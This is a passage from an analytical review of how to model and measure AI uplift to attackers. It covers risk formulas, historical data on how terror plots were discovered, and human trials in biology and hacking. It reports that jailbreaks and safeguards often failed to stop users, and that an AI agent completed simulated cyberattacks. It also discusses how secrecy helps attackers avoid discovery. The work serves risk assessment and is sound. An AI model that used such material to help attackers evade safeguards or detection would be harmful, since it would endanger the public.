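None of the three most relevant published approaches has a separate factor for the chance of avoiding discovery. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* comes closest to the formula above. It calculates expected annual damage from the number of attackers, the attempts each makes, the probability of success and the damage per success. It connects these four factors in a Bayesian network, a diagram in which each variable's probabilities depend on the variables with arrows leading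 to it. Scores on two hacking benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) feed into the four factors. The probability of success is the product of the probabilities for up to 14 steps from MITRE ATT&CK, a widely used catalogue of what attackers do.

In this network, a defender who notices an intruder lowers the intruder's chance of success at that step. The network accounts for fear of the police mainly through the number of attempts. It therefore includes the effects of detection, but readers cannot extract a single figure for how much AI changes an attacker's security. The team also assumes that attackers have full access to the AI system's dangerous abilities. It left out the chance of getting that access because jailbreaks still worked on leading models, but suggests that later versions could multiply risk by it. That factor would cover attackers whom the safeguards stop, but not those whom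 the provider reports after they get the help they want.

The team says little about how defenders might respond to AI, but notes that others could extend the network to include this. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) proposes a different Bayesian network, which Jackson and colleagues say includes defences among its variables. A rate of discovery would fit naturally among those variables. However, standard Bayesian networks cannot directly represent feedback, such as a rise in attacks that leads to more policing and then fewer attacks.

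Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, start from time. A safety case is a structured argument that a system's risk is acceptably low, and theirs concerns novices with less than $30,000 who spend more than two weeks trying to cause large-scale harm. They calculate risk as:

R = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

Here a is the number of attempts a year and D is again the damage per success. The function f(t) describes how long attackers are willing to keep trying, and p(t) is the chance of success after time t. The integral averages p over attackers with different amounts of patience. Uplift is R with the AI system minus R without it.

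In a simplified example with invented figures, half of attackers give up after three months and the other half after a year. Without AI, the first group has a 0% chance of success and the second 4%, an average of 2%. A chatbot without safeguards raises these chances to 4% and 6%, an average of 5%. Safeguards slow attackers down by making them spend time getting round refusals and replacing banned accounts. If this lowers the chances to 1% and 5%, the average is 3%, so the safeguarded chatbot's uplift over no AI is one percentage point per attempt.

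Time matters in this calculation because attackers give up, whereas in exp(−λT) it matters because they get caught. Clymer and colleagues assume that the number of attempts is fixed and that AI affects risk only by changing how long an attempt takes. They treat an account ban as lost time. Their hypothetical developer also reports the worst cases to the police, but their formula has no term for an arrest.

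They accept that some of their assumptions are false, but argue that a developer can make all of them conservative, so that any error overstates the risk. Leaving out arrests is conservative, but leaving out advice on secrecy or the lower chance of discovery when an attacker finishes sooner is not, unless the experts allow for these effects in p(t). An assessor could include them by multiplying by s, but would have to check where f(t) came from. If the experts based f(t) on how long past attackers kept going, it already reflects the arrests that stopped some of them, and multiplying by s would count those arrests twice.

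Clymer and colleagues also warn that their approach is hard to justify where a few requests could lead to significant harm. Operational help with a simple attack may be one such case. If safeguards added an hour to each request, they would greatly delay someone who needs thousands of answers about a weapon, but hardly affect someone who wants a few comments on a plan. The chance that a safeguard leads to the attacker's discovery would then matter more than the delay.

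Lukošiūtė and Swanda treat better evasion of detection as a reason for attackers to use AI more often, but they assign no probability to it. In their framework, the frequency of misuse depends on what an AI system can do and on whether it reduces costs, allows attacks on more targets, is easy to use and helps attackers evade defences. Severity depends on who the attackers are, whether the method is new and whether it brings in more people. The framework helps assessors notice what a capability test leaves out, but two assessors could apply it to the same system and disagree, with no way to measure by how much.

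Lukošiūtė and Swanda tried this approach on chatbots as assistants to hackers, putting 100 technical requests to GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. The models complied with about 90% of the requests and answered roughly half correctly. Lukošiūtė and Swanda rated the risk as only moderate, because they judged that the help saved attackers little money, did not allow attacks on a much larger scale and did not change attackers' ability to evade defences. Those models are now several generations old, so the scores and the rating do not apply to current systems.

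### Where the numbers come from

The SaferAI team took its figures for attacks without AI from threat reports, government agencies, the press and historical cases, mostly from before criminals used AI widely. A cybersecurity expert reviewed each scenario. The team notes that attackers rarely publish their failures and that victims can report only the attacks they detect. This makes attackers' security particularly hard to estimate, because the best-hidden attacks are missing from the data.

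To estimate the effect of AI on ransomware attacks on small companies, the team asked nine of the 43 experts it had approached to estimate each factor. They gave a best guess and a range, discussed their reasons and then estimated again. For the other eight scenarios, the team had Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five different experts, and one human expert checked the answers for implausible figures. On the ransomware scenario, where the team compared the two methods, the AI's estimates of probabilities were within 6% of the human ones on average, but its estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. These differences compound when the factors are multiplied, so the human experts' estimate of the increase in total risk could be more than ten times the AI's.

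The team estimated that the best AI systems of late 2025 raised risk in seven of the nine scenarios and lowered it in the other two. The decreases arose partly because the simulated experts' estimates assumed that AI tools could mislead or slow down capable attackers, and partly because their ranges tended to be narrower than the baseline ranges. The team advises against using the exact numbers for decisions. Its companion paper, *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), is also meant to apply to biological, chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons, where past cases are much rarer and the results would depend even more on expert judgement.

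Estimates of operational help are weaker still. Both benchmarks consist of technical hacking problems, so the experts had to infer from them how good an AI system would be at everything else. They disagreed especially about ransom negotiation, because an AI system that is excellent at coding may not be a good negotiator. The team acknowledges that AI may help with strategy and planning. It says that multi-step hacking problems partly test this, and suggests that future work use more direct tests.

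Clymer and colleagues describe a procedure but report no results. Experts would estimate the number of attempts, the damage, how long attackers persist and their chances of success without AI. Capability tests would show how much the AI system, without safeguards, improves those chances, and paid testers would show how long the safeguards take to defeat. Clymer and colleagues call the result a "toy model" with highly uncertain parameters, but think it is generally better than having no model.

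Better tests will still need a baseline. Jackson and colleagues expect data on attacks carried out without AI to become increasingly hard to find, as attackers start to use it in ways that outsiders can't see. Researchers may then be able to measure uplift only by recruiting people and comparing those who have AI with those who don't. Such trials can estimate c, and perhaps the quality of a plan, but they don't test attacker security, because the participants aren't hiding from the police.

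A developer could estimate part of λ from the tests that Clymer and colleagues propose. The testers keep their accounts but are told each time they would have lost one, so the developer could measure how often monitoring would catch a user and how soon. The developer would still need to find out how often a ban or a report leads the police to act in time. The rate at which family, friends, informers and investigators discover attackers does not depend on the AI system and is best estimated from records of past plots.

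## What past plots show about planning and secrecy

Attackers without AI also had to plan and stay hidden, so an assessor can use their record to decide how much weight to give AI help with planning or secrecy. Researchers have counted how terrorist plots in the United States ended, mainly using court records, government statements and news reports. In the main counts, police and other outsiders stopped many more plots than the plotters' own mistakes did.

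### How plots ended

*The Plots that Failed* (Dahl, 2011) covers 176 unsuccessful plots against American targets at home and abroad between 1987 and 2010. Outsiders, mostly police and intelligence agencies, stopped 128. Another 15 failed during the attempt, the plotters called off nine, and Dahl could not establish the cause for the other 24. Of the 89 plots that outsiders stopped inside the United States, 66 involved informants, undercover agents or tips from the public, and 11 involved intercepted calls or online messages. In five cases the plotters had announced their plans or made public threats.

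Dahl left out successful attacks, but later datasets include them. *Jihadist Terrorist Plots in the United States* (2017), by START, a terrorism research centre at the University of Maryland, covers 121 plots since 1993. Jensen, Doody and colleagues (2023), in *The Mobilization Puzzle*, studied plots of every ideology from 1990 to 2021. The table gives their figures for mass-casualty plots, meaning those intended to kill or injure at least four people.

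| Source | Plots | Stopped by others | Failed or abandoned | Attack carried out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dahl | 176 unsuccessful plots | 73% | 14% | Excluded |
| START | 121 jihadist plots | 82%, at least in part | 13%, at least in part | 21%, at least in part |
| Jensen and colleagues | Mass-casualty plots | 64% | 8% | 28% |

Dahl's row omits plots with no known cause, and START's categories overlap because one plot can be partly foiled and partly successful. Jensen and colleagues count an attack as carried out if the attacker used a weapon, even if he hurt nobody.

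The sources disagree about how the authorities find plots. Jensen and colleagues report that tips from the community exposed 33% of the foiled mass-casualty plots, informants or undercover agents 25%, family or friends about 10%, and surveillance only 2%. START lists surveillance as the main reason 36% of jihadist plots were foiled, ahead of informants at 29% and community tips at 14%. Part of the gap probably arises because Jensen and colleagues recorded how the police first learned of a plot, while START recorded what mainly foiled it.

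A plot against the Fort Dix army base in New Jersey, which Dahl describes, could fit several of these categories. In 2006 a shop employee copying a video saw men firing weapons in it and called the police. The FBI then placed two informants in the group, watched it for more than a year, and arrested the men when some of them tried to buy guns. An assessor who wants to know how often monitoring catches plotters therefore can't take either surveillance figure at face value.

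### How much better attackers could do

These counts also give rough values for the earlier formula, in which an attacker has to avoid being stopped (s), have working means (c) and carry out the attack (e). START's *Mass Casualty Extremist Offenders* (2023) lists 439 mass-casualty plots, of which law enforcement foiled 295 before anyone came to harm. That leaves 144, so s was about 0.33. Of these, 43 hurt nobody, 33 killed or injured one to three people, and 68 killed or injured at least four. If success means at least four casualties, the chance of success for plots that weren't foiled was 68/144, or 0.47. This figure combines c and e, which the data do not separate.

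On these figures, perfect secrecy could at most triple the number of successful attacks, and perfect weapons and execution could roughly double it. However, Jensen and colleagues find that only 9% of mass-casualty plots achieved their goals, compared with 15% in the START brief, and on their figures perfect weapons and execution could quadruple the number of successes. Planning and secrecy both had plenty of room for improvement, but the data do not show which had more. The secrecy estimate assumes that the plotters who were caught would have succeeded as often as the others.

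Jensen and colleagues tested which features of violent plots were associated with success, defined as using a weapon. The odds of success were 79% lower when the plotters had expressed a threat beforehand. Lowering the odds by that much would reduce a 30% chance of success to about 8%. Informants and bystander tips were each associated with odds more than 90% lower.

Military experience, training for the plot and watching the target made no statistically clear difference. This is some evidence that discretion mattered more than operational know-how, although a real effect could be too small or variable for the test to detect. When Jensen and colleagues counted only plots that achieved their goals, expressing a threat had no statistically clear effect either.

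### What the records miss

The datasets probably overstate how often discovery, rather than incompetence, ended a plot. Someone who tries to plan an attack, finds it too difficult and quietly gives up is unlikely to appear in any of them. Jensen and colleagues' database covers people who had taken at least one practical step and were arrested, charged or convicted. Dahl found only nine plots that the plotters called off themselves, and notes that such cases rarely become known. But a chatbot might be most helpful to people who gave up because they did not know what to do next.

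Early arrests also hide technical failures. START had enough information on 114 jihadist plots to tell when the authorities discovered them, and in 61 cases the plotters were still only communicating their intent. The authorities let 12 of those plots run to the final step, mostly in operations where undercover officers supplied weapons that did not work. Nobody knows whether these plotters could have obtained a working weapon by themselves. Some might never have gone that far without the undercover officers, which is why critics raise the possibility of entrapment.

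Another weakness of Dahl's dataset, which he acknowledges, is that it contains only failed plots, so it cannot show whether informants were also present in successful ones. The comparison by Jensen and colleagues addresses this, but their headline finding that 70% of plots fail is easy to misread. It includes plots that the police foiled, and it counts each person in each plot separately, which gives large conspiracies more weight. All these studies rely on public information, but agencies keep some successes secret to protect their sources, and Dahl cites research suggesting that officials exaggerated others.

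More recent figures are less favourable to the authorities. START reports that from January 2023 to October 2024, attackers used their weapons in 53% of incidents, law enforcement foiled 43%, and 4% failed. But the database behind these figures, which Jensen, Kane and colleagues (2025) describe in *Terrorism and Targeted Violence (T2V) in the United States*, also includes hate crimes and violence at schools and workplaces. The higher success rate is therefore not evidence that terrorists have become better at hiding, with or without AI.

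### Security against efficiency

People who plot together can share skills, money and work, but any of them can give the plot away. Political scientist Jacob Shapiro examines the resulting trade-off in *The Terrorist's Dilemma* (2013). Leaders of terrorist groups cannot assume that members will spend money or use violence as instructed, so they need to send orders, ask for reports and check accounts. These messages and records help the authorities find the group. A leader who cuts communication makes the group safer but has less control over what it does.

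Jensen and colleagues found a similar pattern. Each additional connection to other extremists was associated with 26% higher odds of using a weapon, but trying to recruit people for the plot was associated with 82% lower odds. Existing contacts may bring knowledge and help, while approaching new people risks exposure. Neither association was statistically clear when success meant achieving the plot's goals.

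Plotters can avoid much of this risk by working alone. In START's jihadist data, 63% of people who acted alone or may have done so had some success, compared with 21% of all plots. This could reflect the kind of attack they chose, since bombings were more common among the foiled plots and armed assaults among the successful ones. Jensen and colleagues found no statistically clear effect of acting alone after accounting for the plot's difficulty and other differences.

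### Secrecy and technical learning

Secrecy can also make weapons harder to build, because people hiding their work cannot freely ask for help or test what they make. The Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo tried to use biological weapons in the 1990s and failed. CSIS's *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism* notes that the group completed many of the necessary steps with fewer than two dozen technical members and a budget in the millions of dollars. The sect had money, loyal members and people with advanced degrees, so a lack of organisation in the ordinary sense does not explain the failure.

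*Aum Shinrikyo* (2011), a study of the sect's weapons programmes for which Richard Danzig, Marc Sageman and colleagues interviewed former members, describes a small, closed circle in which loyalty to the leader could distort technical decisions. Fear of the police also disrupted the sect's chemical work, which was more successful than its biological work. Early in 1995, after a newspaper reported chemical traces near its compound, the sect destroyed its stock of nerve agent. That March, expecting a police raid, it hurriedly made a new batch for its attack on the Tokyo subway. The attack killed more than a dozen people, and would probably have killed more if the sect had worked undisturbed.

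Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014) compares the large American and Soviet programmes with smaller covert ones. Much of the skill in this work is tacit, like the practical know-how that Kenney describes, and people often learn it from colleagues. She concludes that dividing a programme into sealed units protects its secrets but also separates specialists who need to solve problems together. In the formula, measures that raise s can therefore lower c.

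Effective technical help could weaken this trade-off. A member of a covert group may be able to ask an AI system a question that he could not safely ask an outside expert. The same answer would then help him more than it would help an equally skilled scientist who can consult colleagues, so the right baseline for a covert group is an isolated team rather than an ordinary laboratory. The benefit would be smaller if the skill he lacked were tacit, or if the system's provider noticed the question.

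### The case for gradual change

In their 2026 CSIS brief on AI and terrorism, Daniel Byman and V. S. Subrahmanian draw on this history to argue that terrorist groups are usually conservative about technology. A failed experiment wastes scarce resources and can embarrass or even destroy the group, and extensive testing gives intelligence agencies more chances to find the group. Familiar methods also work well enough, and guns and several types of bomb account for more than 80% of terrorist attacks in the past decade. Groups do adopt new tools, but generally ones that are already widely available, as the Islamic State did with social media.

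Byman and Subrahmanian expect AI to follow this pattern. It can organise information faster, adapt it to the user and suggest ways round problems, which helps people with little training. But many attacks fail because of stress, inexperience, poor discipline or bad logistics, and AI cannot remove these causes. Advanced operations also need trust, money, coordination and real-world experience. They therefore predict "a modest increase in the competence of lower-level actors" rather than a large increase in sophisticated attacks.

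The prediction rests on judgement about past behaviour, and the brief does not estimate how large a modest increase would be. Attackers' past caution about new weapons is also a weaker guide to how people will use chatbots. A group that tries a new bomb design risks an accidental explosion or an arrest, while someone who asks a chatbot to review a plan for a familiar kind of attack can keep his proven method and risks much less, apart from the record he leaves.

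The brief also gives reasons to expect a larger effect. It says that chatbots may help lone attackers plan and evade detection, and that small gains matter where such attackers are already dangerous. It counts 368,944 text-generation models available for download from the website Hugging Face in May 2026. Most are of little interest to an attacker, but a provider could not monitor his use of any that he can run himself. However, Byman and Subrahmanian expect AI to help governments analyse communications, purchases and financial transactions. If it does, s could fall for all plotters, including those who never use AI.

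### Can advice replace organisation?

If poor organisation defeats most plotters, advice on organising could be the most valuable help an AI system gives. It could also be nearly worthless, if plotters lack something that advice can't provide. A chatbot can point out a gap in a plan or explain what order to do tasks in, but it can't supply trustworthy accomplices or steady nerves. Someone who boasts about his plans probably already knows this is unwise, so telling him to keep quiet may make little difference.

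Simple attacks may involve little planning that advice could improve. Jensen and colleagues found that in most recent mass-casualty plots, the perpetrators did little more than identify a target and obtain a weapon, usually a gun. Better advice can help more in plots with several dependent steps, where an inexperienced person might overlook something. It can help less in a large operation that depends on many people working together under pressure, because advice does not give them experience of doing so.

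AI may have a larger effect by reducing the number of people a plotter needs. If a model can do research, translation or technical problem-solving that he would otherwise have given to an accomplice, one fewer person might inform on him. In Shapiro's terms, he gets some of the efficiency of a group without the same loss of security. To measure this effect, testers would need to identify which tasks the model did in place of another person.

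The historical figures allow a rough estimate of how large this effect could be. In the data from Jensen and colleagues, community tips, informants or undercover agents, and reports from family or friends exposed about two-thirds of the foiled mass-casualty plots, or 43% of all mass-casualty plots. If AI let one in ten of these plotters avoid the contact that exposed them, and nobody caught them another way, the share of plots that nobody stops would rise from 36% to about 40.5%, a 12% increase in s. Expected harm would also rise by 12% if everything else stayed the same.

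The true effect could be larger, smaller or negative. Many people who reported plots were bystanders rather than accomplices, and using a model does not stop a neighbour or shop assistant from noticing something. Some plotters also talk to others for company or approval rather than for help with a task. Byman and Subrahmanian note that people increasingly use chatbots as companions, so a plotter might confide in one instead of a friend and leave a record with the company that runs it.

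## Controlled trials that compare people with and without AI

Records of past plots show how attackers failed, but not whether a chatbot would have made a difference. Researchers can partly test this by setting people a task, giving only some of them an AI system, and comparing the results. These trials provide the best evidence on technical uplift and weaker evidence on operational advice, but researchers have hardly used them to study attacker security.

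### How a trial isolates the effect of AI

People who choose to use chatbots may be keener or better at looking things up than people who don't, so they might score differently even without AI. Randomly assigning people to use AI or not tends to even out such differences between the groups. The control group usually has ordinary internet access, a baseline that GAO's tests of chatbots lacked, and the other group has the same access plus AI. Judges score everyone's work in the same way, ideally without knowing who had AI. Researchers should also register their main measure in advance, so that they can't pick the most striking result afterwards.

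Chance can still produce a difference between the groups. A p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one if AI had no effect, and researchers usually call a result statistically significant if its p-value is below 0.05. A 95% confidence interval is more useful for a risk assessment because it gives the range of effects that fit the data reasonably well. "No significant difference" can mean that AI had little effect, if the interval is narrow, or that the trial was too small to tell, if the interval is wide.

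A trial's power is its chance of detecting an effect of a given size. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend at least 95% power to detect the smallest uplift that would cause concern, such as a fivefold improvement, because they consider overlooking a dangerous model worse than raising a false alarm. They also say that researchers who want to claim a model gives no uplift should run an equivalence test, which checks whether the effect falls within limits set beforehand.

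Most of the evidence comes from two sets of planning trials and three technical studies. Mouton, Lucas and Guest, in *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (2024), had teams play the part of terrorists and write attack plans for the research institute RAND. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) describes trials in which people drafted plans for acquiring a biological weapon. (LLMs are large language models, the technology behind chatbots.)

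On the technical side, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial with novices in a real laboratory. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial in which researchers from the AI company Scale AI and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio gave novices biology problems to solve on a computer. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes a hacking trial that the UK AI Security Institute commissioned RAND to run.

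| Trial | Participants | AI models | Time allowed | Measure | Kind of help |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mouton and colleagues | 12 main teams of three | Two unnamed models from 2023, safeguards on | Seven weeks, up to 80 hours each | Viability of a written attack plan | Technical and operational, scored separately |
| Anthropic | Groups of 8–10 | Claude models up to Opus 4, safeguards removed | Up to two days | Quality of a written acquisition plan | Technical and operational, scored together |
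| Hong and colleagues | 153 novices | Leading models of mid-2025, safety classifiers off | 39 four-hour sessions | Completion of laboratory tasks | Technical |
| Zhang and colleagues | 57 novices | Leading models of mid-2025, safeguards on | Up to 13 hours a task | Accuracy of answers and designs | Technical |
| Aguirre and colleagues | 157 novices and technical users | Leading models of 2025, safeguards on | Eight hours | Completion of simulated hacking attacks | Technical |

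### Planning an attack on paper

RAND's trial is now mainly of historical interest as a test of AI, because its models date from summer 2023. Its scoring method is still useful because it separates technical from operational quality. Each team worked on one of four fictional scenarios, which specified the attackers' aims and resources. In every scenario, one team had only the internet, one had the internet and a model RAND calls LLM A, and one had the internet and LLM B.

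Four experts in biology rated each plan's biological feasibility, and four experts in security rated its operational feasibility. The scale ran from 1, for a plan with catastrophic flaws, to 9, for a flawless one. The experts discussed their highest and lowest scores before they settled on final ones. Mouton and colleagues then combined the two ratings:

viability = √(biological feasibility × operational feasibility)

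This is a geometric mean, which penalises a plan that is strong in one respect and weak in the other. It follows the same reasoning as multiplying c and e in the risk formula, since an attack needs both. The average scores were:

| | Internet only | LLM A | LLM B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological feasibility | 4.13 | 3.63 | 3.13 |
| Operational feasibility | 3.06 | 3.94 | 2.81 |
| Viability | 3.52 | 3.64 | 2.96 |

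Across both models, plans made with AI scored 0.22 points lower on viability (p = 0.64). The published team scores imply a 95% interval from about 1.2 points worse to 0.8 points better. Mouton and colleagues acknowledge that they could have detected only a change of about one point or more, and that detecting a difference of 0.22 would have required ten times as many teams. The experts did not rate any plan as satisfactory.

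The combined score can also hide an operational gain. In one scenario, the team with LLM A scored 4.50 for operations and 1.25 for biology, while the team without AI scored 3.00 and 4.25. The viability score for the team with AI was therefore √(4.50 × 1.25), or 2.37, compared with 3.57 for the other team. That ranking is right for an attacker who still needs a biological weapon, but the operational score matters more for one who already has a working weapon, such as the imagined plotter.

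LLM A may not have caused the improvement. Across the four scenarios, its teams scored 0.88 points higher for operations than the teams without AI, but the p-value was 0.14, and the interval for the difference runs from roughly half a point worse to more than two points better. The study also compared two models on two ratings, which gave four chances for a group with AI to score higher by luck. Mouton and colleagues found no conclusive evidence in the chat logs that the better operational plans came from the model.

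Differences between the teams had a larger effect than AI. Two additional teams with operational experience, but little knowledge of biology or language models, received the lowest and third-lowest viability scores of all 15 teams despite having AI. A team skilled at jailbreaking received the highest score, but its members got their biological information mostly from academic papers. Only four experts scored their plan, and they did so without the discussion that lowered the other plans' scores by more than half a point on average. The control group had four teams, too few to expect random assignment to balance such differences.

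The safeguards also affected the result. LLM A refused many detailed questions, so its users went back to ordinary searches. Users of LLM B got more answers but spent time checking them. RAND therefore measured how much help people could get with the 2023 safeguards in place, which may have been less than the models could have given without them.

Anthropic removed the safeguards in its acquisition trials. Biodefence experts graded participants' plans against a detailed list of steps. People with Claude 4 models, especially Claude Opus 4, scored much higher than the internet-only group, and their plans contained far fewer critical failures, meaning mistakes serious enough to ruin a plan. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) lists group sizes of 8 to 10 people, so the exact size of the effect is uncertain.

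Anthropic presents these results as an update to RAND's, because models had improved greatly since 2023. Better models probably explain part of the difference in results, but the trials also differed in their safeguards, time limits and scoring. An acquisition plan involves both scientific choices and logistics, so a single grade can't show whether Claude helped people understand the biology or organise the work. The result supports an uplift in planning but doesn't show how much of it was operational.

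### Anthropic's 2026 trials

Anthropic's more recent trials appear to focus more on science. Its February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6 lists a "creative biology" uplift trial. Its April card for Claude Mythos Preview lists one trial on a virology protocol (a set of laboratory instructions) and another on a "catastrophic biology scenario".

*Section 2*, an online summary of the Mythos Preview card, gives some results from the virology trial. Participants who used Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 critical failures, against 6.6 for those who used Opus 4.6. This shows that the newer model helped more, but not how much either model helped beyond what the internet provides. Average scores ranged from 0.27 for the control group to 0.68 for "agentic Mythos Preview", which probably means the model working largely by itself. If so, dividing 0.68 by 0.27 would not give U.

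The trial measured technical help with written protocols. Such help can correct a scientific mistake, but the participants did not have to carry out the protocols or avoid detection.

In *Claude Fable 5*, its June 2026 system card for Mythos 5 and Fable 5, Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". Anthropic still judged that the model had not crossed the company's threshold for novel weapons, but called this a much less clear judgement than for earlier models. In *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* (CB means chemical and biological), outside reviewers of the next version urged Anthropic to expand its human-run evaluations and work with third parties on new tests. Larger trials would help most when a judgement is this close, because trials with groups of ten can easily miss a moderate effect.

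### Technical help in the laboratory

Good answers on a computer-based test don't guarantee success in the laboratory. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* says that developers' tests arguably miss important physical bottlenecks, and that answering the sceptics would probably require trials in which people do physical work. It also says Anthropic's decision to add safeguards was largely justified as a precaution.

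Hong and colleagues ran the largest public trial of that kind. Their participants, mostly undergraduates, had little or no laboratory experience. They had a fully equipped laboratory, safety training and a goal for each task, but no instructions. Three core tasks represented the steps in making a virus from a known genetic sequence: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus that does not cause disease.

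Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed all three tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so AI could have cut the success rate by three-quarters or more than doubled it. The interval excludes the fivefold uplift that Vaccaro and colleagues use as an example, at least for these people, models and tasks.

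Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. Because so few people succeeded, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure). The main result is therefore evidence against a very large effect, but provides little evidence about a moderate one.

Other measures suggest that AI gave some help. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of people with AI succeeded, compared with 55.3% of people without it (p = 0.059). Among people who attended at least 35 sessions, the rates were 79.7% and 62.5%, a statistically significant difference. For 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked, more people reached the step with AI than without it. A statistical model that pooled all the tasks estimated that AI multiplied the success rate on a typical task by 1.42, with an interval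 from 0.74 to 2.62. The researchers chose this analysis after the trial, and the interval includes 1, which would mean no effect.

AI users also finished the cell-growing task about six days earlier on average. Saving six days would raise s by about 4% at the hypothetical discovery rate used earlier (λ = 0.2 a month). This gain may not carry over to a whole project, because AI users were not clearly faster on the other tasks or on the full sequence.

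The chat records help explain why AI did not help more. The models gave usable step-by-step instructions for growing cells, but often suggested the wrong DNA sequences and materials for assembling DNA. People with AI asked for materials sooner than the control group but were no more likely to ask for the right ones. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because video conveys practical technique better than text. People who used AI more did not succeed more often at growing cells.

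Difficulty with practical technique is only part of the explanation. More than half of the control group learned to grow cells without AI or a teacher, although experts had thought the task depended heavily on tacit skill. Anthropic saw something similar in a 2024 laboratory trial. All eight participants did surprisingly well on basic procedures, and those with Claude did no better than those without.

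### Technical help on a computer

Zhang and colleagues found a much larger effect with models from the same period. Novices with AI answered over 17% of the biology problems correctly, compared with about 5% for those with only the internet. The study describes this as 4.16 times more accurate (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87), but those figures are odds ratios. Accuracy was about 3.4 times as high with AI, and that is the figure to use for U.

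The size of the effect depended on what the control group already had. People with AI did better on seven of the eight sets of tasks. On the eighth, a long virology problem, everyone received the scientific paper that described the underlying method, and AI made no clear difference (the control group scored 0.58 and the AI group 0.53). Developers who give a control group poor search tools may therefore overstate uplift.

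Part of the design was also weaker than full random assignment, because the ten people without a science background, who answered most of the written questions, alternated between working with and without AI in a fixed order. The researchers randomly assigned the other 47, who had technical backgrounds and did the programming tasks. Novices with AI outscored experts without it on three of four tests, but the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question, which may have favoured the novices.

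On many tests, the best AI model working alone beat the novices who used AI. In a molecular biology test, for example, the model scored 0.49 and the assisted novices scored 0.25. Some of the measured uplift therefore came from people passing on a model's answers, and they sometimes made those answers worse. This matters less if an attacker needs only the answer. In a laboratory, an attacker also has to act on it, and most participants in the trial by Hong and colleagues failed at that step.

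Safeguards did little to stop these novices. Nearly 90% of those with AI gave no indication of difficulty getting past them. This figure comes from what participants wrote about the experience, so the models may still have refused some requests.

Aguirre and colleagues found little clear uplift from AI in hacking, even though the step from advice to action should be shorter than in biology because hacking happens on a computer. Their participants attempted three simulated attacks, each made up of several linked steps. On the easiest, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points for novices and 5 points for technical users. Hardly anyone completed the harder attacks, with or without AI, and most estimates for completing a whole attack were not statistically significant. RAND's published summary of the study gives no uncertainty intervals.

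Novices gained most from AI on the first questions of each attack. Aguirre and colleagues think AI may have given novices basic skills, the motivation to continue, or both. Among people who finished a challenge, novices with AI were 2.2 times faster than those without, and technical users with AI were 1.4 times faster. Neither difference was statistically significant, and comparing only finishers partly undoes the random assignment. If AI helps weaker participants finish, for example, they may lower the AI group's average speed and hide some of the benefit.

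This result went out of date quickly. In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) gave the same challenges to Claude Code, a tool that lets Claude carry out a series of actions on a computer. It ran Claude Sonnet and Opus 4.6 and solved each challenge in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. The researchers gave it simple instructions with no real hacking knowledge and stepped in only when a process got stuck.

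The follow-up had no new control group, so it was not another randomised trial. But chance can't explain the difference, since almost nobody had solved the harder challenges in eight hours. People in the original trial used AI as a chatbot and had to carry out its advice themselves. An agent also takes the actions, which removes much of the difference between knowing how to do something and doing it.

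Vaccaro and colleagues suggest using data from earlier trials to predict uplift from a new model's scores on standard tests. Researchers would then run new human trials only as spot checks or when the prediction was worrying. These predictions could fail when the way people use AI changes. For example, a formula based on people asking a chatbot for advice may not predict uplift when an agent does the work.

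### What a control group can and cannot establish

A good control group lets researchers say that AI caused a difference on a particular task, but not that the same difference would appear with another task, attacker or baseline. For example, none of these trials included a group with an experienced human adviser. Hong and colleagues blocked email and messaging so that participants couldn't ask for outside help. This design suits a model of a lone novice, but it can't show whether AI could replace an accomplice. Researchers could find out by adding a group that had an adviser and no AI.

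Average results can also obscure the few people who matter most to the risk. Suppose AI would enable only one novice in 1,000 to complete a dangerous project. A group of 77 would have about a 7% chance of including such a person, so the trial would usually miss the effect. The risk could still be serious if enough people with harmful intent had access to the model. Researchers can partly address this problem by recruiting people with relevant skills or by measuring how close the best participants came to completing the project.

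Trials also fix N, the number of attempts, so they can't measure how AI changes it. Researchers recruit volunteers and usually pay them to attend, whereas a real attacker has to decide to begin and then keep going. The closest evidence from these trials is the early gains that Aguirre and colleagues attribute partly to motivation.

The largest omission is the risk of getting caught. In the laboratory trial, participants chose their materials from a spreadsheet and could attempt each task as often as time allowed. A real attacker would have to buy those materials from suppliers who might become suspicious, and each failure could mean another purchase. He would also have to find somewhere to work and explain his absences, perhaps for months. Hong and colleagues deliberately left out buying materials and setting up a laboratory. Anthropic warns that written planning trials don't test whether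 an attacker could get materials or would persist.

Participants in these trials also didn't have to fear prison, an accidental death or a friend calling the police. A frightened person may rush, abandon a sound plan or ignore good advice. AI might help them stay calm and organised, or they might stop using it for fear of leaving a record. Trials with paid volunteers can't show which is more likely.

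Both groups avoid the same dangers, but these omissions cancel out only if AI leaves the dangers unchanged. If the provider's monitoring halved s, for example, it would offset a doubling of c that a trial had measured correctly. If AI instead replaced an accomplice likely to reveal the plan, the trial would understate the added risk.

### Could researchers test attacker security?

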